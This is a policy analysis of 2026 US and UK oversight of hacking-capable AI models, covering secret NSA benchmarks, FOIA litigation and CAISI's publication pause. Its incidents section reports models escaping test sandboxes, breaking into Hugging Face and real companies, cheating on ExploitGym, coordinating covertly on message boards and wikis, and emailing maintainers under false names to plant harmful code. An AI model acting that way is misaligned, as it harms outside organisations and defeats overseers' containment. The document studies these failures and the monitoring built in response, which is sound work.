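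Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. He said even easily available models such as DeepSeek's could be powerful with good supporting software. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he said (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

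Price helps explain the appeal of open-weight models. In July, AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro costs more to use. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack on AISI's new ranges cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would spend about $140 per success, which is still very little for control of a company's network.

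The NCSC's report does not establish how much of the rise is due to open models, since it also mentions the resellers. Closed models have helped criminals too. The Lawfare article describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

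That last finding weakens the case for reviewing every new open model as a response to these attacks. If the targets had left known weaknesses open, attackers did not need a frontier model to get in. A review would help by limiting attacks that older models can't carry out, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

### A rule that follows the leader

Even if officials dropped the exemption for open models, a "state of the art" rule could still miss them. A five-point margin on Epoch AI's general index covers only models up to about four months behind the leader, so nearly all models that trail by 4 to 7 months would escape review. Open models would stay about as far behind the leader each year, while the hacking ability of models that anyone could download kept rising.

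Covering open models once they reach the frontier could mean two things. If the frontier is whatever the best closed model can do at the time, open models that stayed a steady distance behind would remain exempt indefinitely. If officials instead meant a fixed level, such as the ability of Mythos 5 in June, Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly reached it by the autumn. Even under that definition, there would probably have been no voluntary review, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is Chinese.

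Governments can sometimes test an open-weight model before its weights are public, even if the developer hasn't joined a testing scheme. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders a short warning. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had no power to delay the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights also came out some weeks after its launch.

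Extending the framework to open-weight models would therefore mostly affect future releases from American developers. It would come too late for the older models that Loui described, whose weights attackers can already download, and the strongest open-weight models that AISI and CAISI tested in 2026 all came from China.

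## August to December 2026: secret criteria and who can check them

The June order classifies the NSA's tests and the score that makes a model a covered frontier model. The administration has also kept secret the framework that officials presented to companies on 4 August, although the order does not classify it. Some critics of the scheme accept that the tests need protection and object mainly to the secrecy around the rules that officials and companies are supposed to follow.

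### What the order classifies and what officials withhold

Policymakers had expected to see the framework, according to Axios. On 3 August a White House official said the administration was not "going to broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part would get the details. The order doesn't require publication, so keeping the framework private did not breach it.

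By the end of October the government was giving a different reason. Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects properly classified information. The official may have spoken imprecisely in August, the framework may contain a classified passage, or officials may have classified the framework later.

| Material | Basis for secrecy | Who has it outside government |
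|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | The order classifies them | Not public |
| Threshold | The order classifies it | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Framework | Officials' choice in August, legal exemptions claimed in October | Companies that officials briefed |
| Names of trusted partners | Legal exemptions claimed in October | AI developers that received them by email |
| CAISI's model reviews | An instruction reported in June | Not public |

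### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. According to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026), the Journal cited unnamed sources, who linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

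Despite the pause, in July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, one of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have made an exception for foreign models. The public knows about CAISI's work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer only from the developers and press accounts.

By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the version in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting to that office could make it harder for CAISI to publish a result that embarrasses the White House.

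In his June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His two main reasons were that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid Chinese models with serious security flaws, and that open findings helped other researchers build better tests. A pause in publication that exempted reports on Chinese models would preserve most of the first benefit but much less of the second.

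### Reasons to keep the tests secret

Once a test is public, its answers can get into a model's training data, and a high score may no longer show skill. A developer that wanted to stay under a government threshold and avoid review could also train its model to do badly on the known tasks, or submit it with settings that lower its score. Both are harder if the developer knows neither the tasks nor the threshold.

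Attackers could also learn from a detailed list of tests which kinds of target officials consider most vulnerable to AI. If a test relied on an unpatched flaw, publishing the test would reveal the flaw.

Even if officials kept the threshold secret, publishing every model's score and which models were covered could reveal it. If a model that scored 55% was exempt and one that scored 60% was covered, the threshold would be above 55% and no higher than 60%. Each new result could narrow that range.

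The government also wants to keep the names of trusted partners secret. It says the names come from developers' confidential customer lists. A public list would also show thieves which organisations to break into for a restricted model.

There is little security reason to keep the framework's procedures secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long officials have to answer a developer or how a developer can object. Londoño (2026) makes this point in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts that officials should withhold details that could help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" or the evaluation criteria. The criteria are the hardest of these to publish safely, because a full account of them could come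 close to describing the tests.

### Errors that outsiders can't catch

Outsiders could spot the conflicting apprentice-level scores in the 2024 report on o1 because the US and UK institutes published both figures. If the NSA made a similar mistake, only people with access to the classified results could notice it.

Some errors would be due to chance. If the threshold were 60% on a benchmark of 40 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55% would still reach it slightly less than a third of the time. A developer that knew its model's score and the number of tasks could reasonably ask for another test, but one that knew only that its model was covered would have no basis for the request.

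A model with a true success rate of 65% would miss the same threshold about one time in five. This is the more worrying error because nobody would have a reason to complain, as the developer could release the model and the public would never learn how close it had come to being covered.

The tests could also be accurate but measure the wrong skill. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Outsiders don't know, for example, which hacking skills the NSA weighs most heavily.

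Staffing adds to these doubts. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the agencies building the process, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA, which decides what models are covered, has far more staff.

### No published way to object

The order gives companies no right they can enforce in court, and no public document describes an appeal. EU law, by contrast, lets a developer submit evidence that its model doesn't belong in the regulated group.

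The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns American developers that the government can suspend their main products with little notice, "under criteria the public has never seen". Officials used export controls in that case, not the June order. But Wilson Sonsini warns that covered models could face the same controls, so developers have good reason to want to contest that label.

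Courts offer companies some protection against formal requirements. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing through the order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it, and that judges would quickly block an attempt. Courts offer much less protection when officials make a request and the company agrees, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, because there may be no formal order to challenge.

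The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model. It accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that the secrecy and the president's record of retaliating against opponents leave little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt.

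### An advantage for companies that know the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios. Smaller developers mostly had to rely on press reports.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported the request in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. According to Stan, the coalition argued that keeping the framework secret entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what it says.

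This puts a company whose next model might reach the frontier at a disadvantage, because it can't schedule a launch around a review whose terms it hasn't read, or prepare the security arrangements that officials will expect. It matters less to companies whose models are well behind, since the framework probably won't cover them. The companies that officials briefed also bear most of the burden, because their releases are the ones a review could delay.

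Secrecy can also favour some customers over others. A security company that gets a new model weeks before its rivals has a commercial advantage, and there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. While the partners' names stay secret, voters could not find out if this happened.

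### Whether a secret test can build trust

Londoño argues that the purpose of evaluating models is to give people a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If a model causes harm after a business starts using it, a published evaluation could help show whether the fault lay in the model or in how the business set it up. A secret evaluation can't do this, and it invites suspicion of favouritism when officials clear a model and of political hostility when they hold one back.

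His conclusion that a framework like this is worse than none goes too far, because a confidential test can still protect the public. AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards led OpenAI to update them, which would have helped people even if AISI had published nothing. But officials can't expect credit for improvements nobody can see. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the complaint more bluntly in a post that Fortune quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

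A Semafor columnist agrees that people wouldn't trust secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but thinks the secrecy has a less sinister explanation, which is that officials don't yet have a settled method to hide. The framework's reported vagueness about "state of the art" fits this explanation. If the columnist is right, publishing the criteria would embarrass officials more than it would help attackers.

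### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can use them. The reported framework does not give the executive branch that much power, but what officials did with GPT-5.6 came close.

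Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court in its motion to order the agencies to finish their search by 15 September. It also asked for the records by the end of that month and a "Vaughn index", a list describing each withheld document and the reason for withholding it.

The critics' campaign and the lawsuit overlap. The day after officials met the companies, the website Tech Policy Press published *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), which criticised the secrecy. The site's editor then supported the plaintiff in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Hendrix, 2026). Agreement between the critics and the plaintiff therefore shouldn't count as two independent judgements, although their arguments can still be right.

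In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information.

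The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. It stated that no part could reasonably be separated and released. Bot Mutiny's summary of the index gives these grounds:

| Records | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal or privileged communications |
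| A draft executive order dated 24 May, seven pages | Internal or privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners, 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The claim that the framework is an internal communication may be hard to defend. The privilege for internal deliberation generally protects advice that officials receive before a decision, not the rules they then apply, so it would matter whether the framework was final. A White House official said in August that it was complete. The government has other arguments, since the same exemption covers presidential communications and courts usually defer to officials on national security.

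The government offered the draft of 24 May as its record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft is from three days after President Trump called off the first signing, and the index describes it as including discussion of legal authorities. The government withheld it in full, so the public still doesn't know what legal basis officials claim for the scheme. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

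### A proposal for outside assessors

Officials could let outsiders check the classified benchmark without publishing it. In the Federation of American Scientists proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, Liu argues, no technically qualified party is in place to catch mistakes.

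Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which universities and nonprofit organisations run for the government. Candidates include the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already do classified work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies authorise them.

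According to the proposal, adding another assessor would take time and resources, but the burden would be manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings. The burden would depend on what the assessors did. If they examined every model for ten days, they would use up a third of the government's maximum period of access. An occasional check of the benchmark and its scoring would delay individual releases much less, but could miss a mistake in testing a particular model.

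These centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and includes the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to embarrass an important client. The centres could still catch technical errors, which is the problem Liu mainly wants to solve. Their reports would do little to build public trust if they were also classified.

Liu wants public rules for choosing trusted partners. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or power company could then see whether it might qualify, without officials having to name the organisations they had already chosen.

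### What AISI publishes about its tests

The UK's practice is evidence that a government can publish a lot about its tests while keeping the test material private. Experts wrote most of the institute's 2024 puzzles privately, but the institute still published the scores at each level of difficulty. Its later reports on cyber ranges also give the test conditions and their limitations, so readers can judge how much to rely on a result.

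AISI doesn't publish a score that makes a model subject to special rules, so, unlike the NSA, it has no threshold to protect. If the NSA copied AISI's reports exactly, it would give developers clues about how to stay below its threshold. It could more safely publish general information, such as how many models it tested in a year, how often it repeated a test, and how much a typical score varied between attempts.

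While CAISI is not publishing results, AISI is also the main government source of public hacking results for US models. AISI needs access to those models, and Conner, writing in Lawfare, says it is an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American secrecy could reduce what AISI can publish. Sources told Axios in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The UK government did not respond to Axios's questions.

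### Influence outside the order

Publishing the framework would not reveal everything the government does to influence AI companies. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary scheme was really involuntary preapproval. Conner reached a similar conclusion in Lawfare, as he had in his article for the Center for American Progress. His main evidence is the implicit threat of more export controls like those against Anthropic.

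Federal purchasing can add to the pressure. Officials dropped the idea of making review a condition of government contracts, but a company that sells to agencies still has reason to stay on good terms with them. In his Center for American Progress article, Conner argues that OpenAI took note of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic in their contract dispute. This pressure is weaker for a company with little federal business, and courts can limit it, as when a judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

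The NSA is also a keen user of AI models. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system, according to DiMolfetta. A separate national security directive in June required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

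*The New York Times* reported that the NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos. Officials said the agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to see whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA therefore both judges how dangerous a model's hacking skill is and has its own uses for that skill. Using the model may make its staff better judges, but the agency also has an interest in early access that has nothing to do with protecting the public. Outsiders can't tell how it separates the two roles.

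*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reported that the government's influence went further than the public had known. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three paused.

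The public text of the June order does not provide for such a request. The order covers access to particular models, but officials asked companies to stop a whole line of research, and no public rule set a time limit.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name them, so they may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. Even so, his account is hard to reconcile with the White House's July statement that companies neither needed nor received permission to release models.

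The encryption episode also provides some of the best public evidence in favour of secrecy. Officials and companies kept the progress quiet for months, and the NSA then issued a public warning and guidance on moving to stronger encryption. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used to protect the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. An earlier announcement might have encouraged attackers to look for the same weaknesses before organisations had guidance. VandeHei himself called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

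The NSA disputed the reports two days later, saying it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

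## July to December 2026: incidents that happened before release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests run by the companies or their contractors. Google confirmed similar breaches in September. Testing a model shortly before release is meant to limit what outsiders can do with it. Such testing would not have covered the main model in the most serious case, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

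| Developer | Who ran the test | Date of the breach | Made public | What the models entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | July | 21 July | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, using Irregular's test environment | From April | 30 July | Three organisations |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Not given | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Irregular | Not given | 5 August | One company |
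| Google | Irregular | May | 18 September | Three companies |

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real flaws, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got round this restriction and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

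Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) discussed on an improvised message board were among these. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, so their later attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. They kept attacking because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring system required more.

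Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

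OpenAI (2026) said in its first account of the incident, which it updated a week later, that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It has since isolated its test environments more strictly and now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

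### Irregular's open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs. The incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks in an environment run by Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

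In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

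The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real, a difference that a hacking score would not show. Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic thought this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

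Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A much larger review in September brought the number of incidents found to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

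Meta disclosed much less. It confirmed that a configuration mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. On 7 August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask how and when it had detected the breach and what it had changed. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta had promised a "full retrospective" and that the security expert Katie Moussouris was "taken aback" by how long all three companies had taken to notice.

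Google took longer to disclose its three breaches. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of these incidents, notes that Google had known about them since July but confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the breaches did not need to be disclosed because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it found that a system was real. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on what each company thinks is worth reporting.

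### A government test with the same problem

The UK's AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It had given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. According to the AISI report that Willison quotes, it found 19 cases in 122 attempts at two tasks in which a model took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. AISI reported that these attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

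In its account of tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) reports that two of the 19 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had named the systems that were off limits but had not explained how the models could use the open internet. AISI discovered the problem when its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour.

### What a test tied to release can miss

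OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after about six weeks of government involvement. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent running the unreleased prototype took over an application hosted by a customer of another cloud company the same day. Officials had spent those weeks on GPT-5.6, while the prototype, which would do most of the damage, was still in OpenAI's research network.

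Under the June order, developers can ask about unfinished models. But the government's period of access is counted back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, and a prototype that nobody plans to release has no such date. Officials reportedly wanted models as close to public release as possible, so a developer may have been training and using a model for months before the government sees it.

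Models can be more dangerous inside a company than after release, because staff often run them without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. Anthropic also reported that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did at Irregular.

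Several of the organisations involved now accept that the risk starts before release. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to develop good practice with companies rather than impose requirements. Blunt Rochester went further and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules.

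### The case against checking models before internal use

A government that checked models before companies' own staff used them would have many more models to examine. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Neil Chilson counted six models that companies had released in three months. If companies trained three prototypes for every model they released, testers would have had to examine 24 models instead of six.

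The models would also be less finished, so the results would go out of date sooner. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Examiners who tested the model early in that run would have seen less of either, and would have had to test it repeatedly.

Even a check before staff use would have come too late to prevent some incidents. Willison describes how OpenAI agents left thousands of messages for each other on public wikis during training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found that its sites had been affected too, by edits that seem to have begun on 12 May.

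Delay is also a serious drawback. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had to give safety research first access to its new test environments. A government review would add to these delays and could hold up safety research as well as other work.

Using a hacking test as the check is also risky. Most of these breaches happened because somebody was measuring a model's hacking ability with its safeguards lowered. Running such tests earlier, on models with less safety training, could cause more breaches unless testers contained the models better. AISI's experience suggests that government testers can make this kind of mistake too.

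A high score would also have been little use as a warning in the Irregular cases, because Anthropic's models used basic techniques and the way to the internet was already open. Someone could have prevented those breaches by checking the connection, without knowing the models' scores. In the Hugging Face case, however, the models got out by finding previously unknown flaws, and an earlier measurement of their ability might have persuaded OpenAI to build a stronger barrier. Together, the incidents make a stronger case for inspecting how developers contain and monitor their models than for requiring a benchmark score before staff can use them.

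### OpenAI's pauses and step-by-step review

OpenAI has paused work on its most advanced models twice. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This form of training rewards a model for successful actions. The reasons for the pause were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

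OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, but those measures were evidently not enough.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

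OpenAI's November policy sets three stages for a model (research, use by staff and release to customers) and requires a review before the model moves from one to the next. Training now takes place offline. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026, a Japanese news report).

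This is close to what supporters of earlier checks want, except that OpenAI sets the standard and judges its own models against it. The review before staff use would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the prototype was still at the research stage. The offline training and automatic stops are more relevant to that case.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Letting outsiders work inside the company could make such reviews more independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that risks depend on how developers use and manage their models internally, which evaluators cannot see by testing a model from outside. It recommends giving evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's and having them publish detailed reports at least every three months.

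In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given this kind of access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

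These evaluators can look at prototypes and internal monitoring that a test before release would miss. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already shown that outsiders could do useful work of this kind by investigating the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and publishing their own report. Unlike banks, which must admit their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit these evaluators and negotiated the terms.

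### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission can require developers to provide information. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches, including whether any EU-based organisations had been affected. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

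The Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act on 2 August, after the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The rules already applied, but the timing may give the companies a defence against a fine.

A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed how far the law reaches. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested at the time. Bloomberg's sources, however, said the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

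The exemption seems to fit OpenAI's prototype best, because the company never offered it to customers. It is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just been released to the public when agents running it copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the lawyers are right about the prototype, a developer could keep a model in research indefinitely and the Commission would have no say over how it was tested, however good it was at hacking.
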